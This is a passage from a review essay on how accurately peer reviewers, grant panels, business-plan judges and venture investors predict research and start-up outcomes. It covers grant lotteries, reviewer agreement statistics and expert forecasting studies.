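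A lottery's administrative savings would probably not make up for such a loss. Fang and Casadevall report that the NIH centre in charge of review spent $110 million a year on about 75,000 applications, or roughly $1,500 each. If one in ten succeeds, review costs about $15,000 per award, just over 1% of the $1.2 million average grant in Li and Agha's sample. A lottery would save only part of this, because panels would still have to screen applications. Fang and Casadevall call fairness the main advantage of a lottery, because a woman, a newcomer or a member of a minority whose application passed the screening would have the same chance as anyone else who passed.

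#### Funders that have tried it

In 2013, the Health Research Council of New Zealand became the first major funder to use such a lottery, according to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues, 2025). Its Explorer Grants support early research that might transform a field. Applicants submit six anonymized pages, so reviewers have little to judge except the text. They decide only whether the idea is viable and potentially transformative. The council then assigns random numbers to the proposals that pass and funds them in that order until the money runs out.

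The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany has piloted a grant lottery with an extra step. Reviewers remove the weak proposals and then choose a few, perhaps 1% to 5%, that everyone agrees are the best. The foundation funds these directly and draws lots among the rest. This fits the NIH evidence better than a simple lottery does, because two studies, one by Li and Agha and one by Fang and colleagues, found that scores were most informative at the very top. In a simple lottery with money for half the pool, an outstanding proposal would have only an even chance of funding. Gigerenzer and colleagues caution that reviewers may agree about the top few partly because those applicants are already famous.

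Larger agencies were more hesitant. As of January 2025, the US National Science Foundation, the German Research Foundation and the European Research Council had explored partial lotteries but not adopted them. Gigerenzer and colleagues mention concerns that the public would lose trust in research funding and that scientists want merit to decide. In a survey of 126 applicants to the New Zealand scheme, 63% found a lottery acceptable for exploratory grants, but only 40% favoured one for other kinds of grant. Applicants who had won were the most favourable. Fang and Casadevall answer that societies already use lotteries to allocate school places, residence permits and scarce medical treatment, and that applicants may find bad luck easier to accept than a negative judgement of their work.

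Whether lotteries save applicants time is uncertain. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite a survey in which scientists spent an average of 116 hours on each application to the National Science Foundation. They also describe a simulation in which a lottery reduced wasteful competition when money was scarce, but lowered the average quality of funded projects. In pilot studies, however, applicants spent as long on their proposals with a lottery as without one. That makes sense, because they still have to get past the reviewers to enter the draw.

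The same first stage limits how much a lottery can reduce bias. Reviewers who favour well-known laboratories can still fill the pool with them, and the draw does not correct for this. A larger pool would reduce the problem but also let in weaker proposals. Gigerenzer and colleagues discuss a simpler alternative, giving smaller grants to more people. If a funder can support everything in the top fifth, it matters much less whether reviewers can rank proposals within it. But some research, such as a large clinical trial, cannot be done on a smaller budget.

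Lotteries could also help answer the question that the NIH records leave open. Barnett (2016) raised the political problems of funding by lottery but also saw opportunities for research in it. In *Reply to "Funding by lottery"*, Casadevall and Fang (2016) agreed that a lottery would make it easier to measure a grant's effect on a researcher, since only luck separates the winners from the losers. A funder could also ask reviewers to score every proposal in the pool, then ignore the scores in the draw. The winners' results would show how well the scores predict outcomes across the whole pool, including proposals that a panel would normally reject.

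## Whether the limit lies in the reviewers or in the projects

A lottery is a sensible way to choose among good proposals if nobody could rank them. But if panels rank them badly because they have too few reviewers, or the wrong ones, a funder would do better to improve its panels. Fang and colleagues noted that some grants with poor scores had done very well and some with excellent scores had produced little. They took this as a sign of the "inherent unpredictability of scientific research", in a passage quoted in The Scientist's *NIH Grant Reviews Don’t Predict Success*. But the same pattern would appear if the projects were fairly predictable and reviewers scored them inaccurately.

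Disagreement between reviewers of the same proposal helps to separate the two explanations, because only the reader differs. Comparing experts with other reviewers also helps, because if experts forecast better, proposals contain information that most reviewers miss.

### How far reviewers agree

*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analyses 89,284 complete and comparable reviews from the 134,991 collected from four Norwegian funders. Reviewers scored each application from 1 to 7. The average intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs) ranged from 0.50 to 0.65, below the 0.75 that researchers commonly call good. An ICC of 0.50 means that half the variance in scores comes from differences between applications and the rest from everything else, including which reviewers read the application.

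These ICCs are not comparable with the lower ones, 0.17 to 0.37, from an early study of the US National Science Foundation. The Norwegian figures describe the average of several reviews, while the American ones, according to Hesselberg and colleagues, describe a single review. A single Norwegian review had an ICC of only 0.18 to 0.29.

| Funder | ICC of one review | Average number of reviews | ICC of the average score | Reviews needed for 0.75 |
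|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Dam | 0.18 | 4.6 | 0.50 | 14 |
| Research Council of Norway | 0.23 | 3.5 | 0.50 | 11 |
| Kavli Trust | 0.26 | 4.5 | 0.61 | 9 |
| Norwegian Cancer Society | 0.29 | 4.7 | 0.65 | 8 |

The American figures are in some doubt because *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, a report on a randomized trial, gives almost the same range but describes it as the ICC of averaged ratings. If that is right, single reviewers at the National Science Foundation agreed even less.

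The last column of the table comes from the Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts how reliability grows with the number of reviewers:

R(k) = k × R(1) / (1 + (k − 1) × R(1))

R(1) is the reliability of one review, and R(k) is the reliability of the average of k reviews. Averaging helps because the reviewers' separate errors partly cancel out, while the real differences between applications remain. If R(1) is 0.37, five reviewers give a reliability of just under 0.75 and six give 0.78. If R(1) is 0.17, it takes 15 reviewers to reach 0.75. On the older figures, then, a funder would need between 6 and 15 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, and few funders could find that many. The formula assumes that reviewers make their errors independently.

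Hesselberg and colleagues found that stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variance in disagreement, which they measured as the distance between each score and the application's average. A funder would therefore gain little by adjusting the scores of harsh or lenient reviewers or no longer inviting them. Correcting every score for its reviewer's usual harshness would reduce disagreement by about 1.5%. Differences between applications accounted for another 24.1% of the variance, since some divided their reviewers more than others, and 55.2% remained unexplained.

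Hesselberg and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to ambiguity in the applications and to how particular reviewers react to particular applications. They expect little from reviewer training, and cite a recent review of ten controlled trials that found no clear evidence that any method works. Their data cannot show whether reviewers disagreed about an application because the project's prospects were uncertain or because the project was badly explained. Better writing or clearer criteria would help only in the second case.

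#### Panels that agreed on nothing

*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) reported a more extreme result. In a recreation of NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications, it found no agreement between reviewers of the same application. The outcome of a review seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research. Each reviewer was consistent, but a member of the team said that different people translated the number of weaknesses into a score in quite different ways (quoted in Hamilton, 2018, *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*).

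All of these applications eventually won NIH funding, either at once or after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) show why this matters in *When zero may not be zero*. Using data on the full range of applications to NIH and the American Institute of Biological Sciences, they found that reliability estimated from the best applications alone was often zero.

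The same range restriction that weakens correlations between scores and outcomes also lowers reliability. Reliability is the share of variance that comes from real differences between applications, so it falls when the applications are similar, even if reviewers are just as careful. Suppose one review has a reliability of 0.25 across all applications. Among the best fifth, the variance in quality is only about 22% of the variance across all applications, but the reviewers' errors are just as large. Reliability falls to (0.22 × 0.25) / (0.22 × 0.25 + 0.75), or about 0.07. With only 25 applications, it would be hard to tell 0.07 from zero.

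*How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar value from a larger experiment, in which 412 scientists reviewed 48 proposals, with an average of about 26 reviews for each. Half were proposals that NIH had funded at the first attempt, and half were the original versions of proposals that it funded only after revision. For the overall score, three reviewers gave a reliability of 0.2, and it would take 12 to reach 0.5. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a single review then has a reliability of about 0.08. The low figures from these experiments and the higher ones from Norway could therefore come from reviewers of similar skill.

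Reviewers in this experiment agreed most about the investigator and least about the project's significance. Significance scores would need at least 17 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5. Forscher and colleagues suggest that counting someone's publications and grants is easier than judging the importance of an idea. They add that such counting makes scores more reliable without necessarily making them more valid.

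Range restriction can also make a panel look better than it is if a study measures agreement by how close the scores are. Reviewers who all give strong proposals high marks will agree without being able to rank them. The Foundation Dam's reviewers disagreed by fewer points than those at the other Norwegian funders, yet had the lowest ICC, because they gave most applications similar scores. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found very high agreement in an EU programme and thought the generally high quality of the proposals might partly explain it.

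#### Discussion and disagreement

Panel discussion doesn't seem to make scores more reliable. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites an experiment in which two panels scored the same 65 proposals. The panels' scores after discussion agreed no better than the averages of their members' earlier scores. In another experiment, discussion brought the members of each NIH-style panel closer together but drove different panels further apart. Wang also cites an Australian study in which 59% of 620 funded grants would have lost their funding in at least some simulated new draws of reviewers.

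Reviewers would disagree somewhat even in a well-run system. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, argues that reviewers have to use existing knowledge to judge new knowledge, and that specialists with slightly different training notice different things in the same proposal. He expects this to matter most at the frontier of a field, where reviewers share fewer standards. His survey of experiments also suggests that review is better at filtering out weak submissions than at ranking strong ones.

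In a study of biomedical applications, *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016), pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was fundable in 81% to 82% of the weaker cases, but in only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. Chance probably explains part of the gap. If most scores fall on the unfundable side of the cutoff, even reviewers who score at random will agree more often about weak applications than about strong ones.

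### What disagreement costs

Reliability sets a ceiling on predictive validity. A panel's score can be divided into a consensus, which is the average that an unlimited number of similar reviewers would give, and an error that depends on which reviewers the panel happened to get. The error is unrelated to how the project turns out, so it spreads the scores out without helping them predict anything. This weakens the correlation:

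r(score, outcome) = r(consensus, outcome) × √R

Predictive validity cannot exceed √R, where R is the reliability of the panel's score, because no correlation can exceed 1. The maximum is 0.71 when R is 0.5 and 0.45 when R is 0.2.

Grant scores predict citations much less well than these ceilings would allow. The NIH data imply a correlation of about 0.19 across all applications, after correcting for range restriction. The formula also gives a rough estimate of how well NIH panels would forecast without chance disagreement. If each NIH reviewer is as reliable as one at the Research Council of Norway (0.23) and three of them determine the score, the panel's reliability is 0.47. The correlation between consensus and outcome is then 0.19 / √0.47, or about 0.28. The table shows what other panel sizes would achieve.

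| Reviewers per application | Reliability | Correlation with citations | Variance explained | Expected gain from funding the top-scored of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 1.8% | 0.20 standard deviations |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 3.6% | 0.29 standard deviations |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 4.2% | 0.31 standard deviations |
| 11 | 0.77 | 0.24 | 5.9% | 0.37 standard deviations |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.28 | 7.6% | 0.43 standard deviations |

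On these assumptions, even an unlimited number of reviewers would leave more than 92% of the variance in citations unexplained. Moving from three reviewers to 11 would take 80 extra reviews for every ten applications, and the chosen project would be only 0.08 standard deviations better on average. According to *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*, an NIH simulation found that four reviewers would be ideal, and the agency thought even that would be difficult to achieve everywhere.

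The calculation is rough, because NIH averages the scores of a whole panel after discussion and the reliability of that average is unknown. But figures from the narrower range of good proposals lead to a similar conclusion. If the reliability is 0.2, as in the experiment by Forscher and colleagues, and the correlation is 0.09, as among NIH's top-scoring grants, the consensus would correlate with citations at only 0.20.

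Chance disagreement is therefore unlikely to be the main reason panels forecast citations so poorly. That doesn't prove the projects are unpredictable. A large group of similar reviewers may share a prejudice, or all lack some knowledge that a different reviewer would have. Noise in citation counts would also lower the correlation, even for a perfect judge.

### Whether experts forecast better

Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024) tested whether better-informed reviewers make better forecasts in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*. They studied 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder of mostly medical research. Reviewers had scored the proposals independently before their committee met. Franzoni and colleagues used a language model to measure how closely each proposal resembled the reviewer's publications, and counted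 the quarter of evaluations with the closest match as expert. An endocrinologist could therefore count as an expert on a proposal about pre-diabetes but not on one about brain disorders.

Franzoni and colleagues had outcomes only for funded proposals, which received 2,495 of the evaluations. Across these evaluations, the correlation between reviewers' scores and the logarithm of citations was just 0.01. But experts' scores did predict outcomes. In the main model, a proposal that an expert ranked one fifth lower received about 46% fewer citations. (Franzoni and colleagues give the figure as 63%, but they read a difference in logarithms as a percentage.) Other reviewers' scores had no statistically significant relationship with citations, publications or attention outside academia. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had more influence on funding decisions, but their scores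 were no more predictive.

This suggests that the limit lies partly in the reviewers, since experts could see something that others could not. But experts may have relied on greater knowledge of the applicant rather than on the text, like the close reviewers in Li's NIH study. The foundation also chose who reviewed each proposal, so experts may have received the ones that were easier to forecast. The statistical correction for missing outcomes also assumes that a reviewer's workload affects which proposals win funding but is otherwise unrelated to how they turn out.

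#### Accurate criticism and misplaced enthusiasm

Franzoni and colleagues also found that experts were accurate when they disliked a proposal but made large errors when they liked one. The researchers divided scores and outcomes into fifths, with 1 as the best, and measured how many fifths apart each proposal's score and outcome were. The table gives the results for citations. Its last column shows the average error expected for each score if proposals were equally likely to land in any fifth.

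| Score | Expert evaluations | Experts' average error | Other reviewers' average error | Error with random outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 413 | 2.20 | 1.97 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 195 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 60 | 1.22 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 8 | 1.13 | 1.27 | 1.4 |
| 5 (worst) | 6 | 0.83 | 2.10 | 2.0 |

The estimate of how accurately experts judge bad proposals rests on 14 evaluations, because the foundation rarely funded a proposal that an expert had scored poorly. Nobody knows how the hundreds of other proposals that experts scored poorly would have turned out.

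The method partly explains the experts' errors about good proposals. Experts gave the top score in 61% of their evaluations of funded proposals, but only a fifth of funded proposals can be in the top fifth for citations, so many of those scores had to be wrong. The proposals that experts reviewed also received fewer citations on average than the others, which made every high score look too generous. Even so, the proposals they scored highest typically received about twice as many citations as those they put in the second fifth. Top scores therefore helped somewhat in choosing between projects, even though they were a poor guide to how well a project would do.

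Franzoni and colleagues suggest that experts may overrate the importance of their own field or promote it deliberately. Li similarly found that NIH reviewers favoured work close to their own. Adding more experts would not correct a bias that they share. Hesselberg and colleagues expected specialists to agree more than general panel members, but found about 15% more disagreement in expert reviews. A panel of experts could still forecast outcomes better than a general panel, despite disagreeing more, if its consensus is more closely related to those outcomes.

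In some fields, even specialists may lack the information they need to predict outcomes. According to *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results*, earlier research suggests that experts cannot predict which treatments will succeed. But doctors usually run a large trial only when the answer is in doubt, so the results may be unusually hard to predict.

#### A randomized test

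Random assignment would show whether experts forecast better or just receive easier proposals. Franzoni (2025), in *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance*, registered such a trial in December 2025. The researchers first measure how closely each reviewer's earlier publications match the text of several biomedical proposals. They then randomly assign the reviewer either a close or a distant match and ask for a forecast of the project's impact. They compare the forecasts with actual publications, citations, media mentions and other results. The trial also tests how much averaging several people's forecasts improves accuracy.

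The plan calls for at least 490 forecasts and preferably twice as many. With 490, the trial could reliably detect an advantage of about 0.37 standard deviations, but it could miss a smaller one that would still matter to a funder. In *Causal impact of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes*, Franzoni and Stanaj (2026) expected the trial to run until mid-March 2026 and invited other researchers to predict its findings. No results had appeared by early December 2026.

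### Forecasts that can be checked

Reviewers rarely find out whether they were right, partly because an ordinary score doesn't predict anything specific. *Predicting Progress*, published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes a 2023 pilot in which reviewers made explicit forecasts instead. FAS recruited 20 specialists to review five short life science proposals and received 19 complete reviews. For each of two milestones per proposal, reviewers gave the probability that the project would reach it before 2031. They also predicted how other reviewers would rate its scientific and social impact in 2032 if it did.

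This separates the chance of success from the size of the result, which a single overall score combines. FAS used an impact scale from 1 to 10 on which each extra point doubles the impact. For a single milestone, the expected value is:

expected value = probability of success × 2^(impact score)

A project with a 90% chance of reaching a milestone with an impact score of 5 has an expected value of 0.9 × 32, or about 29. One with a 30% chance of reaching a score of 8 has an expected value of 0.3 × 256, or about 77. A panel that preferred safe projects would choose the first.

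Reviewers mostly liked the method, although some felt they were guessing because the proposals gave so little detail about research methods. One warned that applicants could benefit from vague milestones, which are easier to claim as achieved. FAS recommends that the funder or the reviewers define the milestones.

The pilot shows that reviewers can make such forecasts, but there is no evidence yet that the forecasts are accurate or lead to better choices. It had no control group and too few reviews to show much about anyone's skill. The questions also assumed that each project would win funding by 2025 and receive $50 million over five years. FAS does not make grants, so forecasts about projects that nobody funds can never be checked. A funder that adopted the method would have the same problem with the proposals it rejected, but it could at least learn which reviewers had been right about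 funded projects. The impact forecasts would be less informative than the milestone forecasts, because a later panel with the same prejudices might confirm them.

### Averaging scores or trusting one champion

Averaging reviewers' scores works well if their disagreement is mostly error, but it loses information if a lone enthusiast has noticed something the others missed. This is the argument for a "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given its reviewers such a vote since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation proposes trials in its budget request for 2027, according to Wang.

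Wang tested the idea on papers instead of grants, because a leading machine-learning conference publishes each reviewer's scores for the papers it rejects. The data covered 10,625 rejected papers from 2017 to 2024. For each year, Wang used several rules to select rejected papers, as many as 10% of the number accepted. The table compares their later citations with those of papers drawn at random. A gain of one point means the average selected paper ranked one percentile higher by citations among that year's submissions.

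| Rule for choosing among rejected papers | Gain over a random draw, in percentile points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Highest average score | 6.6 (4.1 to 8.7) |
| Highest single score | 5.6 (3.6 to 8.5) |
| Most disagreement | 1.9 (−0.3 to 4.3) |
| One reviewer far more positive than the others | −1.1 (−3.6 to 1.0) |

Papers with the highest average scores ranked 7.75 points above those with a single strong supporter. A paper's highest single score was also a good predictor on its own, but its advantage disappeared after adjusting for the average. A high score from one reviewer was useful mainly because papers with such scores tended to have good averages.

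The comparison was somewhat unfair to the champions because Wang's measure of lone support removes the effect of the average score. The measure can predict outcomes only if one reviewer's enthusiasm adds information beyond that average. A real reviewer would probably use a golden ticket on a proposal that at least some colleagues also liked. Reviewers at Villum Fonden get only one golden ticket per round, so they may also choose carefully, whereas a formula just picks out unusual scores.

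The reviewers were also judging finished papers, so they did not have to predict whether the research would work. Wang could not verify a citation record for about 30% of the rejected papers. The test compared average citations, but funders want golden tickets to find rare breakthroughs, and a golden ticket rule could find more of these without raising the average.

Evidence from grants is limited to projects that won funding. Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018), in *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, studied the same 227 biomedical awards as Gallo and colleagues and found no link between reviewer disagreement and citations. But a proposal with one enthusiast and several sceptics would usually have been rejected and so missing from their sample. Wang suggests that Villum Fonden's records could provide a better test, since they show which proposals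 reviewers chose to rescue.

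## Judges of business plans and venture pitches

Start-ups often go ahead without the investor or competition that turned them down, so researchers can follow rejected ventures as well as chosen ones. Grant agencies rarely learn how rejected proposals would have turned out, because many of those projects never start. Some judges in the start-up studies read only a short summary, while others investigated the company themselves, but forecasts did not steadily improve as judges had more information.

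### Short summaries

*Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation* (Scott, Shu and Lubynsky, 2020) examines how well 251 experienced entrepreneurs, investors and executives predicted the success of 537 ventures from short summaries, without meeting the founders. The reviewers' judgements predicted success in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, but not in consumer products, consumer web and mobile, or enterprise software.

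The judges were volunteer mentors at a free advice service run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Are "Better" Ideas More Likely to Succeed?* (Scott, Shu and Lubynsky, 2015) describes the method in detail for an earlier sample of 652 ventures. A staff member summarized each idea in plain language, with little about the founders beyond their connection to MIT. The service sent each summary to about 144 mentors, who replied if they wanted to work with the venture. The average venture attracted about six mentors, or 4.5%. Scott and colleagues used the percentage of mentors who replied as each venture's rating. In 2014 they checked which ventures had reached regular sales and found that 22.4% had.

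Ventures rated one standard deviation higher (favored by 2.7 percentage points more of the mentors) were 5.4 percentage points more likely to reach regular sales, which implies a correlation of about 0.13. The most popular of ten ventures would have about a 31% chance of success, compared with 22% for the average venture. When Scott and colleagues controlled for the venture's sector, patents, legal status, founders and contact with mentors, the 5.4-point difference fell to 3.75 points.

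These figures could understate what experts can predict from a summary, because nobody asked the mentors for a forecast. They volunteered for ventures that interested them, and one mentor was most intrigued by the ventures furthest from their own experience. But each rating combined the opinions of far more people than a normal panel has, and a single mentor's interest would have been a much weaker guide.

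Popularity with mentors is unlikely to have caused the ventures' success. The service gave each venture two to four mentors at the start, regardless of how many had volunteered, and didn't tell founders the number of volunteers. The result was also nearly the same when Scott and colleagues counted only interested mentors who never met the venture.

Mentor interest predicted outcomes mainly among the more popular ventures. Ventures in the bottom three fifths by mentor interest did about equally well, those in the next fifth did better, and those in the top fifth did best. The mentors were therefore better at recognizing promising ideas than at telling poor ones from mediocre ones. Li and Agha similarly found that scores at NIH were most informative at the very top.

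#### Why the sectors might differ

In the 2015 version, each extra percentage point in the share of mentors interested raised the chance of regular sales by 2.1 points (standard error 1.0) in the research-heavy sectors and by 0.9 points (standard error 0.9) in the others. Only the first estimate is statistically significant, but the 1.2-point difference between them has a standard error of about 1.3 and could easily be due to chance.

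If the difference is real, Scott and colleagues think the most likely reason is that software ideas change more. A medical device company usually has to stay close to its original invention, while a software company can cheaply try different products until one sells. By the time anyone measures the software company's success, its business would no longer match the summary. In line with this explanation, mentors' interest was a stronger predictor for research-heavy ventures that already had patents or other intellectual property (3.6 points, against 1.4 for those without), though this gap could also be due to chance.

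The mentors may simply have known more about hardware and medicine than about consumer products. Only 7% had worked mainly in consumer web and mobile, the largest sector among the ventures. But 21% had worked mainly in enterprise software, where the mentors' interest predicted success no better. Among the research-heavy ventures, only interest from mentors outside the industry predicted success. There were nearly four times as many outsiders as insiders, so their combined opinion was less noisy. When Scott and colleagues divided the mentors into two groups of similar size, the difference was no longer significant. In the Danish grant study by Franzoni and colleagues, by contrast, only experts' scores predicted citations.

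Patents could also be a sign that a venture was further along and so easier to judge. Scott and colleagues reject this explanation because mentors' interest was less predictive for research-heavy ventures that had already formed a company.

### Full business plans in Nigeria

The judges in *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard* (McKenzie and Sansone, 2019) had much longer documents but did worse. The paper covers the first year of YouWiN!, a Nigerian government programme and the world's largest business plan competition. The plans averaged 13,000 words plus financial projections. Twenty judges with local business experience marked them on ten criteria, including the owner's management skills, the market and the number of jobs the business might create. The judges did not know the applicants' names and spent 30 to 45 minutes on a typical plan.

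The competition awarded 1,200 grants averaging nearly $50,000. It gave 480 to the highest scorers nationally or in their region and assigned the other 720 at random among the remaining semi-finalists. Critics of grant review recommend this kind of partial lottery, and it gave the researchers both funded and unfunded firms across a wide range of scores.

McKenzie and Sansone analysed winners and non-winners separately because the grant improved results. Three years later, they had data on more than 1,050 firms in each group. Among non-winners, firms with higher scores had slightly lower survival, employment, sales and profits, but none of these differences was statistically significant. With a sample this large, a true correlation above about 0.06 between scores and outcomes is unlikely. Among winners, scores predicted only employment, and that link was no longer significant after McKenzie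 and Sansone controlled for grant size.

A few of the separate marks were more informative than the total. Non-winners with better marks for ability to manage did better on all four outcomes, but this was not true of winners. Among winners, a job creation mark one standard deviation higher was associated with 1.1 more workers. The judges' overall impression mark, which gave them the most freedom, did not usefully predict outcomes in either group.

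#### What the models could predict

McKenzie and Sansone then tried several statistical models, including three machine-learning methods that used up to 566 facts about each applicant and business. They trained the models on 80% of the firms and tested them on the rest. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether a non-winner would be in business three years later.

| Basis for the prediction | Correct predictions |
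|---|---|
| The same prediction for every firm | 58.8% |
| Judges' scores for the business plan | About 59% |
| LASSO, a machine-learning method that keeps only the most useful facts | 60.2% |
| Economists' model from an earlier study of YouWiN! | 63.9% |
| Support vector machine, a machine-learning method that allows for curved relationships | 66.2% |
| Economists' model from a Ghanaian competition | 67.1% |
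| Applicant's score on a 12-question puzzle test | 67.1% |

The puzzle test did as well as any other method, but applicants took it only after the competition, so McKenzie and Sansone had to assume that the applicants' ability had not changed. All the methods predicted profits poorly. The best explained about 13% of the variance among non-winners and less than 4% among winners.

The models were somewhat better than the judges at finding the most successful firms. A tenth of the firms chosen at random would include 10% of the eventual top tenth. The judges' highest-scored plans included 13% to 16%, and most models' choices included about 20%. But each test had only about 21 top firms, so the judges found roughly three, compared with the two expected by chance.

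McKenzie and Sansone had only the applicants' answers and the judges' marks, so none of their models used the text of the plans. The models' weak results show that those answers are little help in predicting how a firm will do, but the plans may have contained information that the judges missed.

#### The effect of preselection

The judges saw only applicants who had passed an initial screening. The competition received 23,844 applications, invited the best 6,000 to a four-day course on writing a business plan, and received 4,517 plans. About 5.5% of young Nigerians had a university education, compared with 64% of those invited. Education did little to predict success after the screening, probably because the screening had removed most of the less educated applicants. The course may also have made the plans more alike by teaching weaker applicants to write like stronger ones.

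The follow-up also included only 199 of the roughly 2,100 plans that missed the semi-finals. This range restriction could hide an ability among judges to reject bad plans. McKenzie and Sansone doubt that it explains the whole result. The non-winners' scores ranged from 2 to 73 out of 100, and the worst-scored plans did no worse than the rest. Outcomes also varied widely among non-winners, with a firm at the 90th percentile for employment having 13 times as many workers as one at the 10th. The puzzle test predicted survival among the same preselected firms, so they still differed in ways that could be predicted.

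Unreliable marking could be another reason. A second team re-marked 204 of the plans, and its average score was within 0.4 points of the original. But the averages would be this close even if the two teams had disagreed about nearly every plan, as long as neither was harsher overall. If they did disagree that much, the scores could not have predicted anything.

Hiding the applicants' identities explains little of the judges' poor performance. The judges could not see age or sex, and men in their thirties did better than other applicants. But when McKenzie and Sansone removed age and sex from their models, the models still predicted better than the judges.

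### Competitions that tell founders their scores

Other studies report better forecasts. According to Scott and colleagues, Åstebro and Elhedhli (2006) found that Canadian inventions with better expert evaluations were more likely to reach the market and earned higher returns. Fafchamps and Woodruff found that small firms with better scores in the Ghanaian competition grew more. The Ghanaian firms averaged nine years in business, and McKenzie and Sansone point out that past sales and profits help predict later ones. Most of the Nigerian applicants wanted to start a new firm and had no such record.

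In both studies, the entrepreneurs learned how the experts had rated them, which could have affected what they did next. An inventor with a good report can show it to investors, and one with a bad report may give up. Howell, an economist at New York University, found evidence of this in competitions where founders pitched in person. Ventures that judges ranked higher later raised more money and employed more people, whether or not they won. But negative feedback also made founders more likely to abandon their ventures, so a low rank can contribute to the failure it predicts.

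Howell also found that ventures whose scores or ranks improved were more likely to succeed, and that software ventures learned more than others. The finding about software fits Scott and colleagues' idea that software businesses change too much for an early description to be a good predictor of success.

### A fund that investigates

Venture capital funds gather much more information than competition judges, and they have their own money at stake. *Venture Capital Start-up Selection* (Jang and Kaplan, 2025) uses the records of a small Chicago fund that makes early investments, mostly in software, consumer, digital health and financial technology companies in the American Midwest. The fund considered 8,815 deals between 2015 and 2021. It investigated 366 of them, scoring each company on its team, market, product and prospects for later funding or sale, and invested in 114.

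The table shows how the companies had done by March 2024. To make the groups more comparable, it leaves out companies that the fund rejected for being outside the Midwest.

| Outcome | Not scored | Scored but not backed | Backed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised at least $1 million in venture capital | 24% | 61% | 88% |
| Raised at least $10 million | 7% | 15% | 32% |
| Raised at least $25 million | 3% | 5% | 13% |
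| Raised at least $50 million | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Failed, or raised nothing since 2020 | 56% | 32% | 26% |

The companies the fund backed were about twice as likely to raise $10 million as those it scored and turned down, and more than four times as likely as those it never scored. Still, about two-thirds of the companies it backed never raised that much. The fund also missed most of the successes it saw. Judging from the percentages, about 430 of the Midwestern companies later raised $10 million, and the fund had backed about 36 of them, though it could not have afforded to back them all.

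Part of the gap between scored and unscored companies has little to do with forecasting. The fund rejected 911 deals because the companies were too early-stage, and such companies would normally have raised less by 2024. The fund also relied on other investors' judgement, scoring 13.5% of the deals they referred compared with 2.7% of those it found itself. Referred companies were more likely to raise money in any case.

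The fund may also have helped the companies it chose. Its first investment averaged $110,000, too little to explain much of a later $10 million, but its backing could have attracted other investors. Jang and Kaplan think selection is the more likely explanation, because the fund did not try to help run the companies and many of the companies it turned down got venture capital elsewhere.

Venture capital raised is a measure of other investors' opinions, but it also corresponded to real returns. By the end of 2022, the fund's investments in companies that had raised at least $10 million were worth a median of 3.0 times their cost, compared with 1.0 for the rest. The exception was a company that had raised less than $1 million when a buyer paid almost 70 times what the fund had invested. Without that sale, the average for the less-funded companies would fall from 2.5 times cost to about 1.4.

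#### Judging the team or the business

Companies with high team scores were more likely to raise $1 million, but no more likely to raise $10 million or to survive. Those with high product scores were more likely to raise $10 million and $25 million, and they failed less often. The companies the fund backed had higher team scores than those it turned down, so Jang and Kaplan suggest that the fund gave the team too much weight. Their evidence for this is mixed, because when they controlled for industry and timing, product scores still helped to predict which companies the fund backed, but team scores no longer had a statistically significant effect.

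Jang and Kaplan suggest that team scores predicted only early funding because a start-up needs particular founders to create its product but can replace them once the product sells. Alternatively, the investors who provide the first million may share the fund's liking for strong teams, in which case the team score would be predicting those investors' taste. It is less likely that the fund had already screened out weak teams, because it rarely gave the team as a reason for not scoring a company.

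Most of this fund's companies were software or consumer ventures, and its product scores predicted large successes when its team scores did not. This seems to conflict with Scott and colleagues' suggestion that investors in such ventures should focus more on the founders, because the idea is likely to change. Investigating a company may reveal things about its product that a summary leaves out, such as how customers have responded to it. But only about 27 of the scored companies raised $25 million, so any conclusion about the biggest successes rests on few cases.

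#### Choosing among investments already made

Jang and Kaplan contrast their findings with a 2014 study by Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, who found that a successful fund's scores for its investments were unrelated to how well those investments did. The two results are compatible because Kerr and colleagues looked only at companies the fund had chosen to back, a severe form of range restriction, while Jang and Kaplan also followed the companies their fund had turned down. In the MIT study, too, mentors' interest no longer predicted sales among ventures that had won professional funding.

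Some investors may do better at spotting exceptional companies. *Managing the Unknowable* studied angel investors, who put their own money into very young companies, and argues that their gut feel, a blend of analysis and intuition, can predict extraordinarily profitable investments. Scoring each factor separately and adding up the marks might not capture that blend.

### Whether disagreement is a good sign

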